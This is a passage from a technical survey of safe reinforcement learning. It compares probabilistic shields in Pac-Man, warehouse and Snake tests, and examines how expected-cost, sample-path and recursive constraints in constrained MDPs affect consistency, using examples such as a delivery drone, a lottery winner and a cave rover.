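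| Shield | Corridor | Small drone grid | Large drone grid | Power management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 12.5% | 100% / 24.0% | 100% / 91.2% | 100% / 47.9% |
| Classical | 2.0% / 0% | 20.7% / 0% | 16.0% / 0% | 77.1% / 0% |
| Relative threshold | 73.5% / 12.5% | 100% / 24.0% | 91.5% / 13.9% | 100% / 47.9% |
| Pessimistic | 2.0% / 0% | 20.7% / 0% | 16.0% / 0% | 76.7% / 0% |
| Optimistic | 100% / 12.5% | 100% / 24.2% | 96.7% / 58.6% | 100% / 16.5% |
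| From a log, with memory | 96.8% / 12.5% | 65.6% / 20.0% | 74.3% / 20.0% | 90.8% / 9.7% |
| From a log, without memory | 73.5% / 12.5% | 23.9% / 5.4% | 16.0% / 0% | 92.4% / 15.5% |
| Online | 93.6% / 12.5% | 53.8% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 19.7% | 87.0% / 6.2% |

The pessimistic shield was no more useful than the classical one. In the corridor, both allowed only one choice in fifty, although the agent's own risk was already within the limit. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit on both drone grids. Its low failure rate in power management is probably misleading, because Heck and colleagues estimated the results for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields from simulated 50-step episodes, which miss later failures.

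On the drone grids, the shield built from a log with memory used all the permitted risk and allowed three to five times as many choices as the classical shield. Its advantage shrank under stricter risk limits. In the corridor, it allowed 20.2% of choices with a 10% limit but did no better than the classical shield with a 5% limit.

The relative-threshold shield broke the limit on the small drone grid and in power management. On the large drone grid, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than any of the shields with a safety guarantee, but its rule does not ensure this result.

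Without memory, the share of choices the shield allowed fell from 65.6% to 23.9% on the small drone grid and from 74.3% to 16.0% on the large one. A shield without memory must allow the same actions in a state however the agent got there, so it can't allow a risky action only after a cautious start.

In power management, the shield without memory was slightly more permissive than the shield with memory. Once it learns from the log that an action is acceptable in a state, it can allow that action on every later visit, whereas a shield with memory has to learn about each history separately. The shield without memory also needed only 26.5 MB of computer memory, compared with 391.1 MB for the other shield.

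The new shields were practical to run. Even the slowest could check about 700 choices per second, and none added more than 500 MB to the simulator's memory use. In most tasks, the shield built from a log came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields built from a log with the same agents that had produced the logs, which favoured those shields. The results also show how many choices each shield allowed, not how much reward the agent earned, and the two can differ. At the volcano, a shield that allows only the north dive blocks as many of a greedy agent's choices as one that allows only the south dive, but the drone earns 5 with the first and 4 with the second.

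## A Pac-Man shield that compares each action with the safest one

A designer who doesn't need a guarantee on total risk can more simply compare each action with the safest one available at that moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* introduced this kind of shield in 2018, and Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) published a revised version as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. Their main example is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while chased by ghosts. The shield always leaves the agent at least one action, but it can make the agent's choices inconsistent. Unlike in the tank and volcano examples, this inconsistency remains even if the options are whole plans.

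### How the shield decides

The shield needs a model of how the ghosts move, which Jansen and colleagues build by observing ghosts in small mazes and counting which way they turn, depending on roughly where Pac-Man is. If a ghost turned towards a nearby Pac-Man 30 times out of 40, for example, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.75. The model leaves out the dots, because they don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. Each dot is either present or eaten, so n dots would multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. In the classic maze, leaving them out reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

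For each action a, the shield calculates the lowest achievable risk v(a). This is the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within ten steps if the agent takes that action and then plays as safely as possible. If v* is the risk of the safest action, the shield allows a when

δ × v(a) ≤ v*

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1, and a higher δ makes the shield stricter. At δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions.

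The shield never blocks the safest action, so the agent can still achieve the low risks that the calculation assumes. Jansen and colleagues can therefore calculate the risks in each state separately, without first working out what the shield will block in other states. They store the risks in a table and can change δ later without recalculating them.

The shield uses a relative rule because, in a game with random events, every available action may be dangerous. An absolute threshold can then block all of them, as it did for the delivery drone in 4A, but a relative threshold always allows the safest action.

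### What the rule does not guarantee

The value v(a) is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield doesn't enforce this. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make capture likely.

Suppose Pac-Man is at the entrance to a tunnel full of dots. Turning back carries a risk of 0.01. Moving one step into the tunnel raises the lowest achievable risk to 0.02, and each further step doubles it again. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows every step because none more than doubles the lowest achievable risk. After six steps, that risk is 0.01 × 2⁶ = 0.64.

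The rule also gets weaker as the danger grows. Once the risk of the safest action reaches δ, the shield blocks nothing, because no risk can be higher than 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield lets an agent whose safest action has a risk of 0.5 choose an action certain to end in capture.

If the safest action has no risk, the shield instead blocks every action with any risk, however small δ is, unless δ is exactly zero. Heck and colleagues found that this rule behaved like a classical shield in their test tasks, where the agent could avoid all risk. The relative-threshold shield in their results therefore uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. That shield exceeded the limit on total risk in two of the four tasks.

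To save time, Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results. This may also hide danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another. If ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, Pac-Man could escape either one alone by running the other way. Both calculated risks can therefore be zero, which makes the combined risk zero, even though the two ghosts together are certain to catch Pac-Man.

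Jansen and colleagues also describe a stricter shield, which calculates the risk of each action if the agent then behaves in the riskiest way, and blocks the action if that risk exceeds an absolute limit. With a limit of 0.05, this shield would block the first step into the tunnel, because that step could lead to a risk of 0.64. The limit then holds whatever the agent does next. However, the shield may leave the agent with no allowed action in some states, or restrict it too much to be useful.

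### Closing a corridor the agent doesn't use

The relative rule can also violate contraction consistency. Suppose Pac-Man comes to a junction with three corridors, and nothing after this choice matters. With δ = 0.5, the shield and the agent behave as follows:

| Corridor | Risk | Reward | All three open | Quiet corridor closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.01 | 1 | Allowed | Closed |
| Middle | 0.02 | 5 | Allowed and chosen | Allowed |
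| Busy | 0.04 | 10 | Blocked | Allowed and chosen |

With all three corridors open, the highest risk the shield allows is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and the agent takes the middle corridor. If the quiet corridor closes, the middle one becomes the safest, so the limit rises to 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. The agent then takes the busy corridor, even though the middle one is still open.

In the Pac-Man example, the plan the agent had chosen is still available, with the same risk and reward, unlike in the water tank and volcano examples. The shield's test has changed, because the highest risk it allows depends on whether the quiet corridor is open.

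No fixed limit on the policy's total risk could produce both choices. The limit would have to be below 0.04 to keep the agent out of the busy corridor when all three are open, but at least 0.04 to let it take that corridor every time once the quiet one has closed.

This kind of violation occurs only when the agent loses the safest action and would not have taken it. Losing any other unused action leaves the limit unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice. Adding a safe action can lower the limit. If a fourth corridor opens with a risk of 0.005 and no reward, the limit falls to 0.01. The agent then takes the quiet corridor and earns 1 instead of 5, even though it doesn't use the new corridor.

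### Other rules at the same junction

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of shield as the delivery drone's, which uses an absolute threshold λ and falls back on the safest action.

This rule passes the test because it always chooses the highest available option in one fixed ranking. The actions that meet the threshold come first, in order of reward, followed by the others in order of safety. With λ = 0.02, the ranking at the junction is middle, quiet, busy. The agent takes the middle corridor whether or not the quiet one is open, and takes the busy corridor only if both of the others are closed. With λ = 0.005, no corridor meets the threshold, and the ranking is quiet, middle, busy. Removing an option that the agent didn't choose never changes which remaining option ranks highest. This also holds when options tie,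 provided the agent always breaks ties in the same order.

Under this rule, the shield blocks the busy corridor when a safer one is open and allows it otherwise. A rule can therefore take the alternatives into account without making the agent inconsistent.

The fallback of Brorholt and colleagues instead allows every action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's risk. Suppose the threshold is 0.005 and the margin is 0.02. With all three corridors open, the risk limit is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, and the agent takes the middle one. With the quiet corridor closed, the limit is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and the agent takes the busy one. The agent can switch in the same way under the paper's default settings, a threshold of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, if the three risks are 0.100, 0.108 and 0.116.

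The fault appears only when the shield is using the fallback. If the agent's choice meets the threshold, removing other actions still leaves at least one that meets it, so the shield doesn't use the fallback. But some shields use the fallback often. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues learns its model during training. Before the first update, after 1,000 episodes, almost every action looked unsafe and the shield mostly used the fallback. In an aircraft-avoidance task, it continued to use the fallback heavily. Galesloot and colleagues use a similar margin, including in a small Pac-Man maze with two randomly moving ghosts, where both the threshold and the margin are 0.01.

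A relative rule can also compare chances of staying safe instead of risks. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the shield allows an action if its chance of staying safe is at least λ times the best available chance. If the best chance is 0.75 and λ is 0.6, any action with a chance of at least 0.45 passes. As an absolute threshold, the same λ would require a chance of 0.6, so the absolute rule is stricter. The relative version also permits some risk when a risk-free action is available, which the Pac-Man rule doesn't. It can still fail the consistency test, as the junction shows with λ = 0.975:

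| Rule | Highest risk allowed, all open | Choice | Highest risk allowed, quiet closed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most twice the lowest risk | 0.02 | Middle | 0.04 | Busy |
| At least 0.975 of the best chance of staying safe | 0.035 | Middle | 0.045 | Busy |
| Threshold of 0.02, or else the safest action | 0.02 | Middle | 0.02 | Middle |
| Threshold of 0.005, or else within 0.02 of the lowest risk | 0.03 | Middle | 0.04 | Busy |

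The SAILR filter is also relative, but it doesn't cause the violation. It compares each action with a backup policy, so removing other actions doesn't change the test as long as the backup stays the same.

### Whether the inconsistency is a fault

One argument for the relative rule is that it matters whether the agent could have avoided a risk. Taking the busy corridor adds 0.03 to the lowest achievable risk when the quiet corridor is open, but only 0.02 when the quiet one is closed. Similarly, a driver who takes a dangerous road deserves more criticism if a safe road was open. On this view, taking the busy corridor when a much safer one is available is a different option from taking it when none is, just as, for Sen's dinner guest, taking the last apple was a different act from taking one of two. The agent then never rejects an option it had previously chosen over the same alternatives.

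The argument against is that a ghost catches Pac-Man in the busy corridor four times in a hundred, whether the quiet corridor is open or closed. When the quiet corridor closes, the agent switches from the middle corridor to the busy one, which doubles its risk from 0.02 to 0.04. Yet the agent wasn't going to use the quiet corridor, and the middle one is as safe and rewarding as before. This increase is a fault if the shield is meant to limit the number of accidents.

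An absolute threshold with the safest action as its fallback also leaves at least one action available, without the inconsistency, so that requirement alone doesn't justify the relative rule. The relative rule's advantage is that the agent can still choose between several actions when all of them are dangerous. If two options carry risks of 0.30 and 0.31, as in the SAILR example, and the riskier one is worth ten times as much, the single-action fallback forces the agent to give up most of the reward to reduce its risk by 0.01. A relative rule lets it take the higher-reward option.

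A penalty proportional to risk would give the agent similar freedom without the inconsistency. If the penalty is 3 points per percentage point of risk, the quiet, middle and busy corridors are worth −2, −1 and −2, so the agent takes the middle one whether or not the quiet one is open. But a penalty doesn't set an upper limit on risk. Jansen and colleagues also consider it often undesirable to weight safety against performance, because choosing the weights is much like adjusting rewards by hand until the agent behaves well.

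The argument against the relative rule seems stronger for a machine that could injure people, because the number of injuries depends on all the risks the machine takes, including those it couldn't avoid. The extra freedom is easier to justify in a game or simulation, where the agent needs to explore and an accident only loses it points.

### Relaxing the shield when the agent gets stuck

A strict shield can keep the agent safe but stop it from achieving anything, so Jansen and colleagues propose iterative weakening. When the agent's performance stops improving, the shield lowers δ by a small amount ε, which allows more actions. As soon as the agent makes progress again, δ returns to its original value.

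Suppose δ starts at 0.5 and each reduction lowers it by ε = 0.1. At the junction with all three corridors open, the highest allowed risk rises from 0.02 to 0.025, 0.033 and then 0.05, so the agent can take the busy corridor after three reductions.

Lowering δ to weaken the shield doesn't help if the agent is stuck where it has a risk-free action, such as in a corner with no ghost nearby, because any positive δ still blocks every risky action there. If δ reaches zero, the shield suddenly blocks nothing.

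Iterative weakening also makes the agent's choice depend on its recent progress. The agent might take the middle corridor on one visit to the junction and the busy one on another, even though the corridors, risks and rewards are the same. No option has disappeared, so this doesn't violate contraction consistency, but it could give a learning agent a reason to stall. If the agent wastes one step for each reduction and loses 1 point per step, it loses 3 points by waiting and gains 5 by taking the busy corridor instead of the middle one.

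### Results in the maze and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield, with iterative weakening, on a simple learning agent. Its only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. Each dot earned 10 points and each step cost 1. The game ended with a bonus of 500 if Pac-Man collected every dot, or a loss of 500 if a ghost caught it. The table gives averages over 300 training games:

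| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield made a large difference against one or two ghosts, but the win rate stayed near zero against three or four. According to Jansen and colleagues, looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. By the time the danger appears in the calculation, every action may be high-risk, in which case the relative rule blocks little or nothing. Calculating the ghosts' risks separately may have made the problem worse.

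The score in the largest maze still rose by about 470 points. Nearly every game there ended in capture, so the shielded agent must have earned about 840 points before losing 500. Each dot brings at most 9 points after the step penalty, so the agent collected at least 93 dots per game on average. The same calculation gives a minimum of 41 without the shield. The shielded agent therefore scored higher because it collected more before the ghosts caught it, not because it escaped them.

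The second test took place in a simulated warehouse, where a forklift collects packages from shelves and delivers them to the exit while other forklifts move around. Loading or delivering a package earned 20 points and each step cost 1. Delivering everything earned another 500, and a collision cost 500 and ended the run. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest:

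| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. A designer can therefore save computing time by shielding only the most dangerous places. But even with eight shielded crossings, 29% of the runs failed.

Both tests compare the relative rule with using no shield, so they don't show whether it works better than an absolute threshold. They also don't separate the effect of iterative weakening from that of the basic rule.

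Könighofer and colleagues tested absolute thresholds, with the safest action as the fallback, in a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does, or by cutting the other snake off. The shield calculates risks while the snake travels to the next crossing, instead of using a table prepared in advance. Against one opponent, it could look 17 steps ahead in less than a second, whereas the largest Pac-Man maze had needed about five and a half hours of preparation to look ten steps ahead. Looking further ahead might help against encirclement, but computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

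In one experiment, the rewards encouraged the snake to take risks in order to cut off its opponent. Some of the shields also gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for each action they blocked, so that it could learn which actions were unsafe. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield set to a threshold of 0.01 and another 1,000 without one:

| Shield during training | Wins with a shield afterwards | Wins without a shield afterwards |
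|---|---|---|
| None | 913 | 870 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 906 | 698 |
| Threshold 0.01, with penalties | 919 | 776 |
| Threshold 0.5, with penalties | 925 | 741 |

With the shield, the snake never lost by colliding, only when its opponent finished its apples first. Agents trained with a shield did worse without it than the unshielded agent, even if they had received penalties. In a separate experiment with a more cautious snake, training with a threshold of 0.01 earned slightly less than training with 0.5, because the stricter shield kept the snake away from apples when there was even a slight risk of collision.

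## Limits on expected cost: a lottery winner and a cave rover

A limit on the whole policy avoids the Pac-Man shield's inconsistency, but it can make an agent inconsistent over time. The delivery drone in 4A and the volcano drone at the north vent both had plans that the same limit would forbid if it were applied afresh. The original limit can also forbid an action that a fresh one would allow. The way algorithms find the best policy in a constrained MDP helps explain why.

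### Putting a price on cost

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) names two standard solution methods, Lagrangian optimisation and linear programming. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty λ for each unit of cost. The agent then maximises expected reward minus λ times expected cost, which amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. The algorithm raises λ if the resulting policy's expected cost is above the limit and lowers it if the expected cost is below.

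On the delivery grid with a limit of 0.045, the search looks like this:

| Price of a crash | Value of north | Value of east, then north | Agent's choice | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.6 | 9.1 − 40 × 0.09 = 5.5 | East, then north | 0.09 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 9.1 − 50 × 0.09 = 4.6 | Either | 0 or 0.09 |
| 60 | 4.6 | 9.1 − 60 × 0.09 = 3.7 | North | 0 |

If the penalty on risk is anything other than 50, the agent takes either twice the permitted risk or none. At 50 the two routes score equally, so the agent can choose between them by coin toss and take exactly the permitted risk on average. The best policy has to randomise because no single route carries exactly the permitted risk. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the penalty may switch back and forth between the two routes without ever settling on the coin toss.

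A designer could set a fixed penalty for a crash and drop the limit, but would then have to know in advance how large the penalty should be. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that, more often than not, problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

### Counting visits

Linear programming finds the mixture directly. Its unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), which say how often, on average, the agent takes action a in state s during a run. With discounting, later visits count for less. The programme is:

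- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d
- where, for every state s′, Σₐ x(s′, a) = P(start in s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), and no x is negative.

The last line requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it. Every expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by constants, so standard software can solve the problem. The probability of taking action a in state s is then x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

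On the grid, let y be the average number of times the drone flies east from 3A, which is between 0 and 1. The drone then reaches 4A an average of 0.9y times and flies north from there, so it crashes with probability 0.9y × 0.1 = 0.09y. The limit of 0.045 gives y = 0.5, which is the coin toss again.

Without the cost limit, a linear programme of this kind always has a best solution that doesn't randomise. The limit can rule out that solution and make the best remaining one a mixture of two policies that don't randomise. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, describe optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomisation in any one run. The drone needs only one coin toss because it has one constraint.

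It can toss the coin in 3A or before take-off, with the same result. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, by Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, studies when a randomised policy's visit frequencies are a weighted average of those of simpler policies, as they are here.

Some designers may not want a drone whose safety depends on a random choice. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an efficient approximation method for policies that don't randomise.

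### Two factories and one limit

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that under a limit on expected cost, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle. Chong and colleagues reproduce the abstract example, which is easy to picture as a company shipping a machine to one of two factories.

The machine goes to factory 1 or factory 2, each with probability 0.5, and stays there permanently. At factory 1, the manager has no decision to make, and the machine earns nothing and is out of order 20% of the time. At factory 2, the manager chooses between a slow setting, which earns $10 per hour with at most 5% downtime, and a fast setting, which earns $20 per hour with 10% downtime. The company requires the expected share of downtime, calculated before shipping, to be at most 12.5%.

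The fast setting breaks this limit, because the expected downtime is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the company plans to use the slow setting. But once the machine is at factory 2, a manager who applies the same limit of 0.125 to that factory alone will choose the fast setting, because its downtime there is 0.1.

The best choice at factory 2 thus depends on whether the problem starts there or before shipping. Osogami and Morimura point out in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* that the optimal policy can depend on the initial state for some MDPs with risk-sensitive objectives or constraints, unlike in an ordinary MDP.

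The volcano drone also had to hold back on one branch because of another, but its operator could have given up the north dive to allow the south dive. Factory 2 has to run slowly because breakdowns at factory 1 cause downtime that no decision could prevent.

### The lottery winner

A limit can also become too loose. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who plays a lottery and then either squanders money or saves it. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) set the chance of winning at 0.1 and the maximum allowed probability of bankruptcy at 0.3. In their example, squandering after a win is worth 50 and always ends in bankruptcy, while saving is worth 30 with a bankruptcy risk of 0.05. After a loss, squandering is worth 20 with a risk of 0.4, and saving is worth 10 with a risk of 0.2.

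| After winning | After losing | Expected value | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squander | Squander | 5 + 18 = 23 | 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 |
| Save | Squander | 3 + 18 = 21 | 0.005 + 0.36 = 0.365 |
| Squander | Save | 5 + 9 = 14 | 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 |
| Save | Save | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0.005 + 0.18 = 0.185 |

Among these four plans, the best one within the limit is to squander after winning and save after losing. The winner accepts certain bankruptcy under a rule meant to keep the risk of bankruptcy below 0.3. (Chow and Pavone give the last plan as the solution, but by their own numbers the third is also within the limit and worth 2 more.)

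The plan is acceptable only because winning is unlikely. If the chance of winning is w, the total risk is w + 0.2(1 − w), which stays within 0.3 as long as w is at most 0.125. If w were 0.2, the total risk would be 0.36, and the winner would have to save.

This result depends on ruling out randomisation, as the price method shows. Squandering after losing adds 10 in value for 0.2 in risk, or 50 per unit of risk, whereas squandering after winning adds 20 for 0.95, or about 21 per unit. A person who can toss a weighted coin should therefore use the spare risk on the losing branch. The best plan is to save after winning and, after losing, to squander with probability 0.115 / 0.18, or about 0.64. This plan is worth 17.75 and uses the whole limit of 0.3.

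The inconsistency now appears on the losing branch, where the risk is about 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.33 and would exceed a fresh limit of 0.3. If squandering after winning were worth 100 instead of 50, it would add about 74 per unit of risk, so the winner would squander even when randomisation is allowed.

Limits on other measures of risk can have stranger effects. Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on the variance of total cost. An agent loses either 0 or 10 in the first stage, each with probability 0.5. If it always loses 10 in the second stage, its total loss is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the best policy is to lose 20 in the second stage whenever it lost nothing in the first. The agent deliberately loses an extra 10 in the lucky case so that its total loss is always 20, with zero variance.

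### The cave rover

In the lottery the state itself changes, but an agent can also become inconsistent just by learning something. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to pass through a cave. Driving over rocks damages its wheels at a cost of 10, and the expected cost must be at most 5. The rover can't observe the terrain directly, but it has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and it updates the probability of rocks after each reading. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent acts on the probabilities of possible states.

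In a simplified version, the rover can bypass the tunnels at the start, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. Otherwise it drives up to the tunnels and takes a reading. Before the reading, tunnel A has a 0.5 probability of being rocky. Half the time the reading is bad, which raises that probability to 0.8 and makes the expected cost of tunnel A 8. Otherwise the reading is good, and the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected cost to 2. Driving through tunnel A earns a reward of 12 in either case. After a bad reading, the rover can take another tunnel that meets the limit but earns no reward.

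| Plan | Expected reward | Expected cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass the tunnels | 10 | 5 |
| Enter A whatever the news | 12 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 |
| Enter A only after good news | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | At most 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 |

The best plan is to enter tunnel A whatever the news. After bad news, the rover drives into a tunnel that is probably full of rocks, at an expected cost of 8, even though another option would keep the expected cost within the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They add that forbidding randomisation doesn't prevent it, because this plan is not random.

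The rover doesn't use the sensor reading in this plan, since it does the same thing after either result. The limit lets the low cost after a good reading offset the high cost after a bad one.

### Replanning midway

Many robots replan as they go. Suppose the rover sets off with the plan worth 12, receives bad news and replans with the same limit of 5. Tunnel A is now over the limit, so the rover takes the other tunnel and earns nothing. After good news, it enters A and earns 12. Its average reward is therefore 6, even though every plan it had at the start was worth at least 10.

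The rover would have done better to take the bypass. Replanning avoids the expected cost of 8, but only after the rover has given up the bypass, which is worth 10. If the rover's initial planning accounted for later replanning, it could compare 6 for the tunnels with 10 for the bypass and avoid the tunnels.

After bad news, the rover's options have the same rewards and costs as in the original plan. Only the expected-cost test has changed, because its average no longer includes the cases where the news is good.

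### Letting the remaining limit change

Chong and colleagues respond that the original plan is still optimal at later points, but for a problem with a different limit. The remaining limit is whatever the other branches leave unused, divided by the probability of reaching the present state:

| Situation | Limit at the start | Used on other branches | Probability of this branch | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
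| Machine at factory 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Lottery winner | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Rover after bad news | 5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Delivery drone in 4A | 0.095 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.106 |

With these limits, each plan remains acceptable. The slow setting meets the limit of 0.05, the rover may incur a cost of 8, and the drone's risk of 0.1 in 4A is below 0.106. Chong and colleagues prove the result for long-run averages, as in the factory example, when a suitable weight on cost exists. The same weight then applies at every state the policy can reach, although the limit changes, so an agent that maximises reward minus weighted cost has no reason to change its plan.

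On the grid, for example, the penalty was 50 per unit of risk when the limit was 0.045. In 4A, flying north is worth 9 − 50 × 0.1 = 4 and flying east is worth −50, so a drone that tossed heads continues north. But if the drone applies the limit of 0.045 again in 4A, no penalty can keep it within the limit, because even the safest action there has a risk of 0.1.

Carpentier and colleagues make a similar point about a dam. The operator sells electricity over twelve periods and must end with the reservoir at or above a set level with probability 0.9. The penalty for missing that level is chosen to achieve this probability, and it depends on the starting water level and the required probability. If the operator solves the problem again in a later period with the old penalty, the probability from that point on may not be 0.9. Carpentier and colleagues restore time consistency by adding the current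 constraint level to the state. The constraint level may rise on some branches and fall on others, but its expected value stays the same. In the factory example, the constraint level becomes 0.2 at factory 1 and 0.05 at factory 2, which average 0.125.

The changing limit explains the plans, but not all of them are reasonable. The lottery winner's limit of 1.2 is higher than any probability can be, so it rules out nothing. The rover's limit after bad news depends on what the rover would have done after good news. Ho and colleagues object that this prevents an algorithm from solving the two branches separately, as planning methods for ordinary MDPs do to save time.

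Whether the changing limit is acceptable depends on what the original limit protects. If the company has promised a customer at most 12.5% average downtime across a large fleet of machines, factory 1 uses up most of the allowance, so it is right to run factory 2 slowly. But if each factory's workers are entitled to a machine that works 87.5% of the time, breakdowns at factory 1 are no reason to slow down factory 2.

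### Applying the limit to every path

Haviv proposes a sample-path constraint, a limit that every run must meet. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) defines it as requiring the long-run average cost to be below a given value with probability one. For some classes of MDP this is equivalent to a limit on expected average cost, but for many others the two constraints allow different policies.

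The sample-path constraint forbids the lottery winner to squander the money, because losses on other tickets no longer affect what the winner may do. In another version by Chong and colleagues, both the winner and the loser have the option to buy a yacht. The constraint allows only the winner to buy one, because the winner would still be within the limit.

But no policy meets this constraint in the factory example, as Haviv also noticed. The machine goes to factory 1 half the time, and its downtime there is always 0.2, above the limit of 0.125. Ross and Varadarajan (1991), in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, prove that if any policy meets the constraint, there is a nearly optimal one based only on the current state. Their result doesn't apply to the factory example because no policy there meets the constraint.

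Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the decision-maker controls. In the factory example, the limit of 0.125 would apply to factory 2 but not to factory 1. The manager may then use the fast setting, and the plan is the same before and after shipping. However, the expected downtime rises to 0.15, so this solution suits a company that cares more about each decision than about the fleet's total.

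A limit on each run also makes sense when each run has its own budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that an expected-cost limit doesn't directly express whether an agent stays within its budget on an individual request. If the limit on average cost is 10, for instance, the agent can spend 20 on half of its requests and nothing on the rest.

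For the cave rover, Ho and colleagues consider a worst-case limit too strict. Driving over rocks costs 10, so such a limit would keep the rover out of any tunnel with even a tiny chance of rocks. In problems where the agent can't observe the state directly, it can rarely rule out that chance.

### Applying the limit after every history

Ho and colleagues instead keep the limit on expected cost but apply it after every history the policy can reach. The requirement, which they call a recursive constraint, is

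expected cost so far + γᵗ × expected cost from now on ≤ limit

where t is the number of steps taken. The agent can keep track of it with a remaining limit, which starts at the original value. After each step, the agent subtracts the expected cost of that step and divides by γ. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 5, a first step that costs 1.4 leaves (5 − 1.4) / 0.9 = 4. Dividing by γ is necessary because the original limit counts later costs at a discount.

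Unlike the remaining limit in the reply by Chong and colleagues, this one depends only on the path the agent has followed. The rover has incurred no cost when it receives bad news, so its remaining limit is still 5, not 8, and it may not enter tunnel A. Approaching the tunnels is therefore worth only 6, so the best plan is to take the bypass, which is worth 10, and replanning later wouldn't change that plan.

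The constraint still allows bad luck. After good news, the rover could enter tunnel A at an expected cost of 2, and one time in five it would hit rocks and incur a cost of 10. But the rover can no longer accept a high expected cost after bad news on the grounds that the cost would have been low after good news.

Ho and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies the recursive constraint, at least one of the best such policies is deterministic. The agent's own actions are part of the history, so the constraint applies after any random choice has been made. Each action the agent might choose must therefore lead to an acceptable continuation on its own, so the agent can choose the one with the highest reward instead of randomising. Ho and colleagues also prove that the best policy satisfies Bellman's principle once the state includes the remaining limit.

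These properties can lower the return or leave no feasible policy. On the delivery grid with a limit of 0.095, the recursive constraint forbids flying east, because the drone may end up in 4A, where its lowest risk is 0.1. The return falls from 9.1 to 4.6. In the factory example, a limit of 0.125 after every history leaves no feasible policy, just as a limit on every path does.

Gan and Mandal's version sets a separate limit for each state and compares it only with the expected cost from that point on. For example, an agent might have a limit of 5 in every state and have already incurred a cost of 4. Without discounting, Ho and colleagues' rule allows a further expected cost of 1, while Gan and Mandal's still allows 5. Gan and Mandal's version suits systems that should meet the same standard in each new situation regardless of earlier costs, such as a robot that comes to a narrow passage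 near people. It also prevents the agent from offsetting high costs late in a run with low costs earlier.

Under such limits, the best policy may need memory. In Gan and Mandal's example, a run starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃, where the agent can do nothing or take an action with reward 1 and cost 1. The limit is 0 in s₁ and 1 in the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state must do nothing in s₃, because otherwise runs from s₁ would exceed the limit of 0. A policy with memory can take the action only on runs from s₂, for an average reward of γ/2, or 0.45 with γ = 0.9.

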